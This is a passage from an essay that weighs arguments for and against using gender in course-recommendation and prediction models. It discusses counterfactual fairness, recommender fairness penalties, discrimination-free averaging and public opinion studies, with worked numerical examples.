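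The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the rule discriminated against individuals by race. An applicant could lose a referral to someone with a lower score. The groups were also crude, since a well-schooled black applicant got the same adjustment as one from a failing school. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

### Estimating what a student would have achieved

Group norming removes the whole difference between groups, whatever its cause. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes removing only the part caused by the protected attribute. It defines a prediction as fair to a woman if it would have been the same had she been a man. Changing only the gender code in her record would not test this, because her school might have treated her differently as a man and her grades might have changed as well.

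The modeller first uses a person's record and group to infer background factors that the group did not cause, then changes the person's group and recalculates the rest of the record from the same background factors.

For example, suppose discouragement has lowered women's mathematics grades by 0.4, so that women average 2.8 and men 3.2:

mathematics grade = 3.2 − 0.4 × (woman) + u

Here u stands for everything about the student that gender did not affect. A woman with a 3.0 has a u of 0.2, and a man with a 3.0 has a u of −0.2. If she had been a man, her grade would have been 3.4. A blind model gives them the same prediction, which is unfair to her by this definition because her prediction would have been higher if she had been a man. A model that uses only u is fair by this definition, and it ranks her above him. The modeller cannot work out u without knowing gender, so removing gender's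 influence requires using gender. In this simple case, using u gives the same result as subtracting each group's average, as same-sex norms do.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on 21,790 American law students, using their race, sex, college grades and entrance test scores to predict their first-year law grades. They assumed that race and sex affected all the recorded grades and scores, so none of these could be used directly. They therefore imagined a hidden quantity K, the student's "knowledge", which has the same distribution in every group. Each grade or score depends on K, race and sex. College grades, for instance, vary around

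b + w₁K + w₂ × (race) + w₃ × (sex)

and the other two outcomes have similar equations. The researchers fitted the weights to the records of past students, estimated each student's K and predicted law grades from K alone. Two students with identical grades but different races can thus have different estimates of K.

They also tried a simpler version, which predicts college grades and test scores from race and sex, subtracts those predictions from the actual values, and uses the differences.

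The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for a blind model, 0.918 for the subtraction method and 0.929 for K. These results show how compensation differs from the accuracy argument. Kusner and colleagues class the most accurate model, the one with every feature, as unfair because it uses race and sex to reproduce the recorded law grades more closely. Their own models' errors were about 5% to 6% higher.

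The experiment is weak evidence about gender because nearly all the effect came from race. Sex had so little effect on grades and test scores in the fitted model that even the ordinary models passed the fairness test for it. In running that test, the researchers also assumed that their own account of how race, sex and knowledge produce grades was true.

Later researchers have built on that account more than they have checked it. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) uses the same equations and adds students who change how much they know in response to a prediction. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) starts from the same causal structure but compares a different kind of counterfactual, which can favour different models. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) estimates the hidden factor using Kusner and colleagues' method,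 for black and white students only. Its error is 1.054, compared with 1.086 for the original K method on the same test, and it still removes most of the remaining unfairness. But its guarantee also depends on the causal model being right, and bias can remain if estimated ability is still mixed up with race.

### When the records are missing rather than wrong

Discouragement can also leave the data with too few records from women. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) studied this problem in recommenders that predict how much a student will like a course from the ratings of students with similar tastes. If few women take science courses, the system has few ratings from women who enjoy them, and it may underestimate how much other women would like them.

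They proposed four measures of the problem, each of which compares a model's errors for women and men, course by course:

- Value unfairness is the difference in average error when the direction counts. If predictions are half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men, it is 1.
- Absolute unfairness compares only the size of the errors. In the same example it is 0, because both groups' predictions are off by half a point.
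- Underestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too low, which matters if the worst mistake is to miss a course the student would have loved.
- Overestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too high, which matters if students waste time on unsuitable suggestions.

The correction adds one of these measures, as a penalty, to the quantity that the model minimises in training. The model then accepts a somewhat worse fit to the ratings if that makes its errors more even. Gender is used to compute the penalty, but a student's recommendations come from her ratings.

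Yao and Huang tested this on 400 simulated students and 300 courses. Four in five of the women disliked science and technology courses, and four in five of the men liked them. Students who liked a type of course had an 80% chance of rating any course of that type positively, and the others had a 20% chance. They also skewed which ratings the model received. Because Yao and Huang had invented the students, they could compare the model's predictions with the students' true tastes.

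With no penalty, value unfairness was 0.649 and the squared error was 0.317. Penalising value unfairness cut them to 0.245 and 0.130, so the fairer model was also much more accurate. Penalising the gap between women's and men's average predictions, a version of demographic parity, barely changed the error and raised value unfairness to 0.697. On real film ratings, penalising value unfairness lowered it only from 0.234 to 0.223 and hardly changed accuracy.

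This method compensates for missing records but treats the existing ratings as accurate. Yao and Huang acknowledge that a woman may give a course a low rating because the class was unwelcoming. In that case, their penalty would help the model learn that women dislike the subject.

### Fixing each group's share of a course

FaiREO, the re-ranking system by Polyzou and colleagues, goes further and adjusts who sees each course whatever the scores suggest. Its designers express its two goals, fair shares and good recommendations, as two numbers. For each group, O is the fraction of its recommendations that are out of line with the target. If 10 too few women see a course, and the 80 women in the department receive five suggestions each, that course adds 10/400, or 2.5%, to the women's figure. Q is the fraction of the group's total recommendation score that the changes sacrifice. The program takes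 the worst-off group on each measure and tries to minimise

V = αO + (1 − α)Q

where the university chooses α, the weight on fair shares. At each step it makes the single swap on a single student's list that reduces V the most, and it stops when no swap helps. A better version then accepts a limited number of harmful swaps, in case they open the way to a better solution.

Polyzou and colleagues tested the method on three semesters of computer science students at the University of Minnesota. In the largest semester, with 188 students, 16.5% of the worst-off group's recommendations were initially out of line. An α of 0.1 cut this to 9.2%, and an α of 0.9 cut it to 1.3%. Across all three semesters, they reduced the figure to 2% or less while losing under 10% of the recommendation score. But the data did not include gender. They grouped students by how many credits they had brought with them,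 as a rough guide to family income, so the method's effect on women and men is untested.

FaiREO assumes that the original scores correctly measure how well a course suits a student, even though its stated motive is that enrolment records are biased. If the scores are correct, the 10% loss means that some students see courses that suit them less. If the scores are biased, part of that loss is not real, but nobody can tell which part.

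FaiREO's default target amounts to demographic parity in every course. Yao and Huang had rejected parity because women's and men's preferences differ, so enforcing it can make the recommendations worse. A defender of parity will answer that those preferences result from steering, an argument that Holland and Prediger left unresolved.

### The size of the correction

Every method of compensating has to specify how much of the gap to remove. In the mathematics example, if discouragement explains the whole 0.4 difference, a woman with a 3.0 should rank with a man who has a 3.4. If it explains a quarter, she should rank with a man who has a 3.1, and if it explains none, with a man who has a 3.0. The records look the same in all three cases. More generally, Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit any given data, and that even experiments on every variable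 would not settle which is right.

Part of the claim can be tested. If school mathematics grades understate women's ability and the programming course treats everyone fairly, women should do better in the course than men with the same mathematics grade. The accuracy argument began with this pattern, and a model given gender will learn the correction without any causal theory. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance. If drivers of one race prefer red cars but are no more dangerous, and aggressive drivers of every race also prefer them, then adding race to a simple model stops it from overcharging that group. Compensation goes beyond accuracy only when unfairness has also affected the outcome. The records can no longer confirm the unfairness in that case, so the university again needs outside evidence.

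Decades of research have not settled what causes sex differences in interests. Hansen reports that most theorists favoured learning and environment but also accepted some role for heredity, because interests appear early and stay stable. Su, Rounds and Armstrong, in a meta-analysis of interest inventories, note that sex differences have not shrunk appreciably since the 1930s, although women's opportunities have changed enormously. Morris (2016), in *Vocational Interests in the United States*, finds a slight narrowing among recent 18-to-22-year-olds. The persistence of these differences counts against the hope that they would fade as soon as careers opened up. It doesn't refute Prediger and Cole, whose claim was about whether people would be satisfied in new kinds of work, and it doesn't show how much is due to heredity and how much to lasting habits of upbringing.

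Even if the causal account is correct, a score that removes the effect of unequal preparation no longer forecasts the student's grade. If a woman would have earned a 3.2 with fair schooling but will probably earn a 2.8, showing her 3.2 as a predicted grade is misleading, and she may enrol without the extra help she needs. A university that wants to compensate would do better to recommend the course, show her the 2.8 forecast, and offer a preparatory class. Prediger and Cole gave similar advice about careers. They wanted the suggestions based on a woman's interest score to include engineering if it fitted her interests, and the counsellor to tell her separately about the barriers she would face.

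### Why doing nothing is also a choice

Defenders of compensation have a strong reply to the complaint that they rely on a guess, because using uncorrected scores also relies on one. Prediger and Cole, following earlier work by Nancy Cole and Gary Hanson, argue that without good evidence about women's satisfaction in new fields, anyone who scores an inventory has to accept one hypothesis or the other about whether the effects of upbringing will last. Reporting raw totals assumes that they will. Raw totals also depend on which questions the publisher chose, so they are not neutral. When another researcher wrote a new set of items for Holland's six types, women's and men's average scores were much closer together. Likewise, a university that leaves its records uncorrected has in effect chosen a correction of zero, and it has to justify that choice too.

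This shows that a judgement is unavoidable, but it gives no reason to prefer a full correction to a small one. For that, Prediger and Cole compare the consequences of each kind of error. A woman who doesn't want to do engineering can ignore an inventory that suggests it, but a woman who would have loved it may not find out if the inventory never does. So when the causes are uncertain, it makes sense to err towards suggesting too much.

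The length of the list determines how far this carries over to course recommenders. An inventory or an online catalogue can add a suggestion without removing another. FaiREO shows each student five courses, so each course it adds for balance displaces another. In most cases, the displaced course scored at least as well for that student, and she may never find out about it.

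## The case against: people should not be scored by their gender

The accuracy and compensation arguments both allow a university to predict different grades for a woman and a man with otherwise identical records, as long as it has a good reason. Many people object to this even when the prediction is accurate, and some object even when it helps the student. They object for several different reasons, which rule out different uses of gender.

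### "Don't judge me by my group"

An employer who believes that women leave jobs more often than men may hesitate to hire any woman. *Differences that make a difference*, a chapter on computerised profiling, imagines a well-qualified, ambitious woman who never considered leaving a job to raise children. She asks the employer not to judge her by her group.

A student could say the same about the programming course. In the version where women earn 0.4 less than men with the same mathematics grade, suppose the whole gap comes from earlier experience. At every mathematics grade, 60% of the men and 20% of the women have programmed before, and those who have earn a full grade more than those who haven't. The university has no record of who has programmed before, so an aware model gives each woman the average for women with her mathematics grade. For a woman with experience, that prediction is 0.8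 too low. A blind model's prediction for her would be 0.6 too low in a class that is half women.

The aware model is still more accurate overall. Its better predictions for the 70% of students who fit their group's pattern (men with experience and women without it) come with worse predictions for the 30% who don't, such as the woman with experience.

But the blind model also generalises from other people, since it predicts her grade from what students with her mathematics grade went on to earn. So she can't object to the gender-aware model just because it generalises. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discusses an ideal of individualised justice, under which people deserve to be assessed as unique individuals. Taken literally, that ideal would rule out all recommenders.

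Philosophers have looked for a version of the ideal that condemns fewer acts. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, tests the idea that it is wrong to treat someone as an interchangeable member of a type. Her counterexample is a lost five-year-old in a grocery shop who looks for help from someone in an official-looking uniform. Any employee would do, so the child is treating the employee as interchangeable, but she isn't wronging anyone.

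Two other versions avoid this problem. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating people as individuals means using all relevant information that is reasonably available. This supports including gender whenever it helps to predict the grade, and also asking students whether they have programmed before. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for autonomy. He thinks it permits generalising but requires giving proper weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life. A model could meet this standard by considering a woman's past courses as well as her gender, but it would fail if it ignored her years of programming because gender already predicted well enough.

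Beeghly argues that neither version explains in general when stereotyping is wrong, though she keeps a smaller role for the objection. Both versions still give a university reason to ask students about their experience. In the example, a model given data on who has programmed before makes none of these errors and gives gender no weight. If the university could easily ask but relies on gender instead, the experienced woman has a fair complaint.

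### Why gender and not a mathematics grade?

If generalising is not wrong in itself, critics need a reason to treat gender differently from a mathematics grade. Calling gender irrelevant is not enough. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) notes that courts sometimes call race and sex irrelevant, although both help to predict many outcomes that banks and employers care about. The law and ordinary morality restrict the use of race and sex even when using them would be rational.

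People don't choose their gender, which is one possible reason not to score them by it, but this doesn't explain why gender deserves special protection. Students don't choose their age or first language either, and few people would object to a recommender that took account of a student still learning English. Religion is usually a protected attribute too, even though people can change it. A deduction for being a woman may be more frustrating than one for a poor mathematics grade, because a student can do something about the grade.

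A history of subordination better explains why gender matters morally and month of birth does not. Legal philosophers disagree about what makes such distinctions wrong. Hellman's earlier view was that they are wrong when they demean people, while Tarunabh Khaitan focuses on whether they entrench the disadvantage of groups that already suffer widely. On either view, it matters which group is disadvantaged. Lowering women's scores in programming repeats an old insult and helps to keep women out of a well-paid field, while raising their scores does neither. These accounts therefore support a rule against lowering women's scores in programming, which is narrower than a rule against scoring anyone by gender.

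Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, proposes asking why sex predicts the trait in question. She argues that if past injustice is a plausible explanation, the state should presume that using sex is wrong. Her main example is a 1973 Supreme Court case about benefits for the spouses of US service members. Sex accurately predicted who had a dependent spouse, but probably because injustice had kept women out of work. Sex also predicts how many push-ups a person can do, but injustice is unlikely to be the cause, so different fitness requirements for women and men may be acceptable.

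Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* answers the accuracy argument by pointing out that better predictions don't help when past injustice has created real differences between people. If school computing clubs shut girls out, a deduction of 0.4 may be accurate and still disadvantage women a second time for the same unfairness.

A university also needs less evidence to follow Hellman's rule than to compensate women. Compensation requires knowing how much of the gap unfairness explains, whereas the rule requires only a plausible case that unfairness is the cause, so uncertainty about the cause counts against using gender. In a 2020 draft, Hellman also distinguishes a duty to compensate victims of injustice from limits on how institutions may treat them. A university could accept those limits and leave gender out of its model without accepting a duty to raise women's scores.

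Models that ignore gender can also compound injustice, which is a difficulty for critics of models that use it. Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* that neutral rules can do this when they fall harder on one group. A recommender that relies on mathematics grades, for example, passes on the effect of any discouragement at school, and correcting for that effect may require using gender.

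The rule can also block uses of gender that help women. Suppose women do better in programming than men with the same mathematics grade because only the most determined women got through a hostile school system. Injustice then explains why gender predicts performance in programming, so the rule counts against a model that uses gender, even though that model would show the course to more women. It is hard to see how showing them the course would compound the injustice they suffered. Hellman also limits her claim to government bodies, so it would cover a state university but not necessarily a commercial course platform.

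### What an advisor might take from a low score

Many universities show predictions to advisors, often with the reasons behind them. If "female" appears among the reasons for a low predicted grade in programming, an advisor who already suspects that women are worse at it may take this as confirmation. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) raises this concern mainly about race and about predictions of which students will drop out or fail. It warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an instructor expects a student to do badly and then acts in ways that bring this about.

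This kind of mistake can be hard to detect in course advice, because if an advisor talks a woman out of a programming course, she never gets the grade that might have proved the advisor wrong.

The university could leave gender off the list of reasons. That would make the stereotype less obvious, but it would also keep students from learning why they got a low score and challenging it. Advisors might still notice that women's scores tend to be lower.

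It is uncertain how often any of this happens. Baker and colleagues present it as a risk and suggest testing it, for example by measuring users' racist beliefs before and after several months of using a system. The concern is much weaker if students receive the recommendations directly, with no advisor involved.

### What gender does to an educational prediction

Baker and colleagues' other arguments are more specific to education. A prediction that a student will struggle is most useful when it suggests how to help. An advisor can do something about frequent absences or late starts on assignments, but a school cannot act on a student's gender.

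Using gender can also hide progress. Suppose the university introduces a preparatory class that closes the gap in programming grades. A model trained on earlier students would keep deducting 0.4 from women's predicted grades, including those of women who had taken the class. Retraining on new records would eventually fix this, but students might get outdated advice for several years first.

Gender could also displace a correlated feature that is more informative about the individual, because machine-learning methods tend to give little weight to features that add little once others are in the model. According to Baker and colleagues, a single demographic feature accounted for more than a quarter of the model's predictive power in some systems already in use. In the programming example, a model might rely on gender and drop an incomplete record of who had attended computing clubs.

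Baker and colleagues' own illustration of crowding out is less convincing. Homeless students miss more school, and homelessness also makes them less likely to graduate for other reasons. Baker and colleagues argue that including homelessness in a model makes the effect of absence harder to see. But if homelessness is left out, the estimated effect of absence will include some of the harm of homelessness, and the school may expect too much from improving attendance. The same omitted-variable bias is a reason to include gender. Crowding out is a better argument when a method drops correlated features entirely, or when there are too few records to separate their effects.

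#### When the grade itself may be biased

Baker and colleagues also describe a 2013 conference paper by Wolff and colleagues, who predicted course grades more accurately by adding a demographic feature they did not name. When questioned at the conference, they said it was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged racial group got lower course grades. Wolff and colleagues saw adding the feature as a better way to identify students at risk.

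Baker and colleagues saw this as a clear case of a model learning the instructors' bias. If instructors are marking these students down, telling them that the students are at high risk won't help and may seem to justify the low marks. The university should use the statistics to investigate the grading.

The comparison suggests bias but doesn't prove it. If the course grade also depended on a final exam, for example, students with the same assignment marks could have earned different grades. Until a university has checked its grading with anonymous marking, a gain in accuracy from adding race or gender is as much a reason to check the grading as to keep the feature.

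#### Students whose need the model hides

Members of the favoured group can also lose out. Baker and colleagues give the example of a white male student from a wealthy family who is failing classes and often absent. A model that relies heavily on demographics could still rate him as low-risk, and he might not get the support he needs.

In the programming example, the aware model overestimates the grade of a man with no experience by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the blind model. The recommender may show him a course he isn't ready for and give no sign that he needs the preparatory class. The error is smaller if other features reflect his lack of preparation, so the problem is most serious in models with little other data about the student.

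#### Why recommendations may carry less risk

Baker and colleagues think demographic features may be less risky when the student sees the result and makes the choice, or when little is at stake. This description fits practice problem recommendations well, but it fits course recommendations less well because missing a course can affect a career.

Even optional suggestions can exaggerate a small difference between groups. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women would prefer programming to design. A recommender that uses only gender and makes one suggestion per student would be right most often by showing programming to every man and design to every woman. If students tend to follow the suggestions, the next enrolment records will show a much larger difference. The recommender would also be wrong for the 45% of each group who preferred the other subject.

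Real recommenders use more information than this, so the effect should be smaller. But it still shows why a small average difference is a poor reason to give women and men different lists. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers should use demographic data to check models for fairness, and use it for prediction sparingly and only with a clear justification.

### Is leaving gender out a way of ignoring inequality?

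Some researchers think the blind model is the one that needs defending. Yu and colleagues (2021) argued that models of college dropout should include demographic features even when these barely improve the predictions. They wrote that deliberately leaving the features out could be seen as "colourblind" ideology, which critics consider racist because it helps preserve the status quo.

Baker and colleagues accept that a model blind to race could encourage what the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva calls colour-blind racism, in which people justify racial inequality without openly appealing to race. People might invoke equal opportunity in the abstract, or claim that racism no longer matters much. If a dashboard lists only absences and suspensions, a school leader may blame students for results that partly reflect unfair discipline.

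Baker and colleagues reply that adding race to a predictive model could encourage another form of the racism Bonilla-Silva describes, in which people explain inequality by supposed cultural failings, such as a group not valuing education. A school leader who sees race listed as a risk factor might draw that conclusion and overlook what the school is doing wrong. Baker and colleagues add that a university can leave race out of its predictions and still study racial differences and check the model's accuracy for each group.

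This is a good answer to the claim that leaving out demographic features is racist in itself. It doesn't show that a blind model does less harm, because that depends on how people interpret what they see, which neither side has measured. More practically, Baker and colleagues suggest explaining the context of a feature that the school can act on. In the programming case, an advisor could see that a woman has no experience because her school offered no computing classes. That explanation supports recommending the preparatory class without blaming her or suggesting that women are bad at programming.

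### Students who don't fit the categories

A model can use only the categories in its data. Baker and colleagues note that, until recently, most institutions recorded non-binary and transgender people as either male or female, with no option to choose the category that fit them best. A wrong entry is already a problem when the field is used only for administration, but when a recommender uses it, the entry also changes which courses the student sees.

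In the version of the programming course where women earn lower grades, a transgender woman who corrects her record from male to female sees her predicted grade fall by 0.4, although nothing about her preparation has changed. This adjustment assumes that "female" means the same on her record as on other women's. But if the gap exists because boys got more encouragement to program, the relevant fact is how people treated her at school, which the gender field does not record.

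Adding a third category makes the record more accurate, but as with small courses, there may be too few records to make a reliable prediction. With only four past non-binary students, and grades as varied as in the earlier small-course example, the standard error of their average grade would be about 0.4, as large as the gap between women and men. A university could give non-binary students the blind prediction instead, but it would have to explain why that is good enough for them and not for everyone else.

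People within each category also differ widely. Baker and colleagues note the same problem with race: "Asian" in British records covers people with Chinese, Indian and Pakistani backgrounds, groups with very different histories in Britain. "Women" likewise includes students from schools with excellent computing departments and students from schools with none, so a group average can be accurate and still describe many members badly.

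A recommender that leaves gender out still does not identify these students, and an audit that compares only women and men will miss them too. But a badly chosen category in an audit makes it less informative without directly changing anyone's recommendations.

### What the public thinks

Surveys suggest that many people dislike the use of gender in automated decisions. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 people without AI training wrote their own fairness tests for a credit-rating model. They produced 47 criteria in total. Half named features that the model should not use at all, and one asked why a lender would need to collect gender.

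Eight participants accepted some features in the training data if they had little or no influence on the predictions. Giving gender a weight of zero has the same effect on applicants as leaving it out. Participants also wanted to exclude features that the law does not protect, such as whether the applicant had a telephone, so their objections were not only about discrimination against protected groups.

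One participant's test required that changing only a person's gender never change the prediction, and that women and men receive good credit ratings at equal rates. A model can meet both requirements if women and men have similar financial records. If their records differ, a lender that ignores gender will often fail the second requirement. The obvious fix, a separate cut-off for each gender, would violate the first.

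The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how common each view is. The sample was small, and before participants wrote their criteria, the researchers explained which features the law protects. This explanation may have encouraged participants to focus on excluding features.

*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) tested whether such views change when people learn that leaving out gender can hurt women. It surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 American adults about software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial, asking half about race and half about gender. Among those who got no further information, 90% preferred a race-blind tool and 65% preferred a gender-blind one. Only about 60 of them answered the gender question, so the 65% could easily be off by ten points.

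Other participants first read a short argument that a gender-blind tool overestimates the risk women pose, because women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes after release. Their average answer was close to the midpoint between preferring the blind tool and preferring the aware one. The shift was clear for race but only just statistically significant for gender. Nyarko and colleagues separately surveyed computer scientists and lawyers, who responded much as the public did.

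In another part of the experiment, the blind tool released half of the women and half of the men, while the aware tool released between 30% and 70% of the women, depending on the scenario. Support for the aware tool rose with that share. When asked to choose a reason for leaving out gender or race, most respondents chose the principle that it is wrong to categorise people this way. But even those respondents viewed the aware tool more favourably after reading that the blind one could hurt the group.

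For many people, then, the objection to using gender depends partly on who they believe will be harmed. If the same is true of courses, they might accept an aware recommender that shows programming to more women and reject one that shows it to fewer. But people may judge courses differently, because a bad recommendation is less serious than being wrongly jailed. Respondents also read a one-sided argument that described the blind tool as discriminatory. The results therefore show that opinions can change, but not where they would settle after a proper debate.

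People seem harder to persuade with an argument about past injustice. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms for hiring or bail. Some read about an algorithm that treated similar people equally whatever their group, and others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. The equal-treatment algorithm got better ratings in both settings. In hiring, liberals supported the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups more than conservatives did, but support did not differ significantly by participants' gender.

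Some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unfair to marginalised groups. Reading this had no detectable effect on how they rated the algorithms. The descriptions did not mention women, and the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a university that wants public support for using gender would probably do better to show that its gender-blind model underestimates women than to argue that women deserve a bonus for past unfairness.

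## Middle positions: gender in training or audits only, or only where each group gains

Two policies fall between scoring students by gender and refusing to record it. A university can use gender to build or check its model but keep it out of each student's score. Or it can include gender in the score only if women and men both get better predictions than they would without it.

### Scoring everyone at the average gender

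Many institutions are not allowed to use gender but do use features that correlate with it. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to keep such features without letting them stand in for gender, and tried it on data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers. The modeller fits a model with every feature, including gender, then scores each person using the population's average value of gender instead of the person's own.

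In the original version of the programming course, women earn 0.4 more than men with the same mathematics grade, and the fitted formula is

grade = −0.2 + (prior grade) + 0.4 × (woman)

Half the students are women, so the average value of "woman" is 0.5. Every student gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the predicted grade equals the prior grade. A blind model makes the same predictions. The woman with a 2.9 in mathematics, who can expect a 3.1, still gets a prediction of 2.9 and doesn't see the course.

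The method does nothing about under-prediction. It always gives two students who differ only in gender the same score, so it cannot predict different grades for them.

The method does matter when a feature is related to gender. Suppose the university also records who took physics at school, and that three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women did. Taking physics is unrelated to the mathematics grade, but students who took it score 0.3 higher in programming than students of the same gender who did not. Suppose also that this is the version of the course in which women score 0.4 lower than men with the same record.

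A blind model gives physics a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Women make up a quarter of the students who took physics and three quarters of those who didn't, so taking physics also indicates that a student is probably a man, and the model adds half of the 0.4 gap to the weight on physics. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the weight at 0.3, because the fitted model has already assigned the other 0.2 to gender. The table shows each student's grade relative to the grade expected for a man with the same mathematics grade who didn't take physics.

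| Student | Expected grade | Blind prediction | Prediction at average gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without physics | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Woman with physics | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Man without physics | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Man with physics | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Both models' predictions are too high for women and too low for men. The blind model's errors range from 0.1 to 0.3, depending on whether the student fits the pattern for their gender. With averaging, every error is 0.2, so the differences between predictions for students of the same gender are correct. Women's average prediction is 0.25 below men's in the blind model and 0.15 below with averaging. The 0.15 gap remains because fewer women took physics. If schools steered girls away from physics, averaging leaves the effect of that steering in place.

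Averaging can also work against women. If they earn 0.4 more than men with the same record, the blind model cuts the weight on physics to 0.1, because students who haven't taken physics are more likely to be women. Restoring the weight to 0.3 widens the gap between men's and women's average predictions from 0.05 to 0.15. A university that wants to show programming to more women should check whether women earn more or less than men with the same record before it adopts the method.

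Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, recommend the same method for race in pretrial release decisions. Their example uses 100 invented defendants, half of them Black, and the Black defendants more often have a criminal record. A record adds 71 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date in the blind model and 54 with averaging. The gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants is 60 points when race is an input, 35 in the blind model and 27 with averaging, so averaging leaves most of the blind model's gap in place.

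### Whose grades are the right ones?

Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) make a related argument in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*. They point out that regulators want decisions free of discrimination but also want organisations to collect as little personal data as possible. These goals conflict because a modeller needs the protected attribute to separate its effect from the effects of other features.

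*Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) gives an invented example in which monthly salaries start at 1,000 and rise by 100 for each year of education, but employers pay immigrants 500 less. Immigrants also have less education. A model fitted without ethnicity starts at 602 and adds 128 for each year, so it recommends salaries that are too low for people with little education, most of whom are immigrants. Fitting the model with ethnicity recovers the true formula, and the modeller can then replace the ethnicity term with a constant.

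The choice of constant depends on whose salaries are right. If natives are paid correctly, the constant should be zero, and if immigrants are, it should be −500. Žliobaitė suggests the average, here −250, because the majority's salaries are probably correct. In the programming course where women earn 0.4 less, averaging takes 0.2 off every prediction, whereas treating men's grades as the standard takes off nothing. With a fixed cut-off of 3.0, some students would see the course under one choice but not the other. If the university only ranks students for a limited number of places, the constant doesn't matter.

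Yang and Dobbie's other proposal is to fit the model to white defendants alone, in case discriminatory policing has distorted the records of Black defendants, and then apply it to everyone. A university could similarly fit its model to men alone. This would correct for biased marking if that was why the women's grades were lower. If the women really were less prepared, the model would overestimate their grades by 0.4.

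Insurers have extended averaging to more complicated models. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes how the insurer calculates a customer's expected cost under each value of the protected attribute, then averages the results using the same weights for everyone. A model that ignores gender also averages, but its weights depend on how likely the customer is to be a woman, given their other features. As a result, a price that ignored gender still varied with it through smoking status in simulated data in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025).

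Averaging works less well when a feature predicts outcomes differently for women and men. In the earlier example of a sales firm, managers' ratings predicted men's sales but not women's. Averaging the women's and men's formulas would give ratings half their proper weight for men, and would still count them in women's scores, where they should have no weight.

There is also more than one way to define a price that doesn't respond to gender. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares an alternative with the averaged price in a simulation where men cost more to insure. The averaged price lies between the accurate prices for women and men, but for the riskiest customers the alternative is higher than even the accurate price for men. "Removing the influence of gender" therefore doesn't determine what a person's score should be.

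### Penalties in training

A developer who wants women and men to see a course at similar rates, without using gender in the score, can add a penalty to training, as Islam and colleagues did in their career recommender. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × (gap between women and men)

where the developer chooses λ, the importance of closing the gap.

The finished model can close the gap only by changing the weights on other features. In the physics example, it could give physics no weight, but that would make it less accurate. Now suppose the records also show who sang in the school choir, which has nothing to do with programming. Three quarters of the women and one quarter of the men did. The most accurate formula that gives women and men the same average prediction adds 0.15 for physics and 0.15 for choir. A woman who took only physics then gets the same score as a woman who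 only sang in the choir, although the first can expect a grade 0.3 higher.

Lipton and colleagues make this criticism with a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, in which men averaged 11 years of work experience and women 5, and past employers had hired on experience alone. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring, but women tended to have longer hair. A standard fairness constraint raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's, partly by favoring applicants with long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers, and some long-haired men with too little experience gained them.

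The hair-length example is unrealistic, but Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in real applications to a computer science master's programme. The data covered about 9,000 applications over 11 years, and admission rates for women and men were within one percentage point of each other. To simulate a biased record, they changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The constraint still changed 43 applicants in the test data from admit to reject, including five women whose records looked more like men's.

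They compared the constraint with separate cut-offs for each group, which use gender openly, and set the cut-offs to be about as accurate as the constrained model. The table covers the three datasets in which gender was the protected attribute. Each figure is the lower group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the higher group's, so 100% means the two rates are equal.

| Dataset | No correction | Constraint in training | Separate cut-offs |
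|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions | 71.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| High income | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |

The constraint made things slightly worse on two of the three. This is partly due to the particular software, which solves the problem only approximately and also lost a lot of accuracy on the credit data. On the admissions data it could not get beyond 77.6%, while separate cut-offs reached nearly 100% and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

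Better software would not reverse the result, because Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs for women and men are always at least as accurate as any other rule that recommends a course to the same number of each. Separate cut-offs pick the women and the men who are most likely to succeed, given everything in the record, so any other rule has to replace some of them with people who are no more likely to succeed. The proof assumes that the modeller knows these chances exactly, and it counts a prediction as accurate if it matches the record, even when the record is biased.

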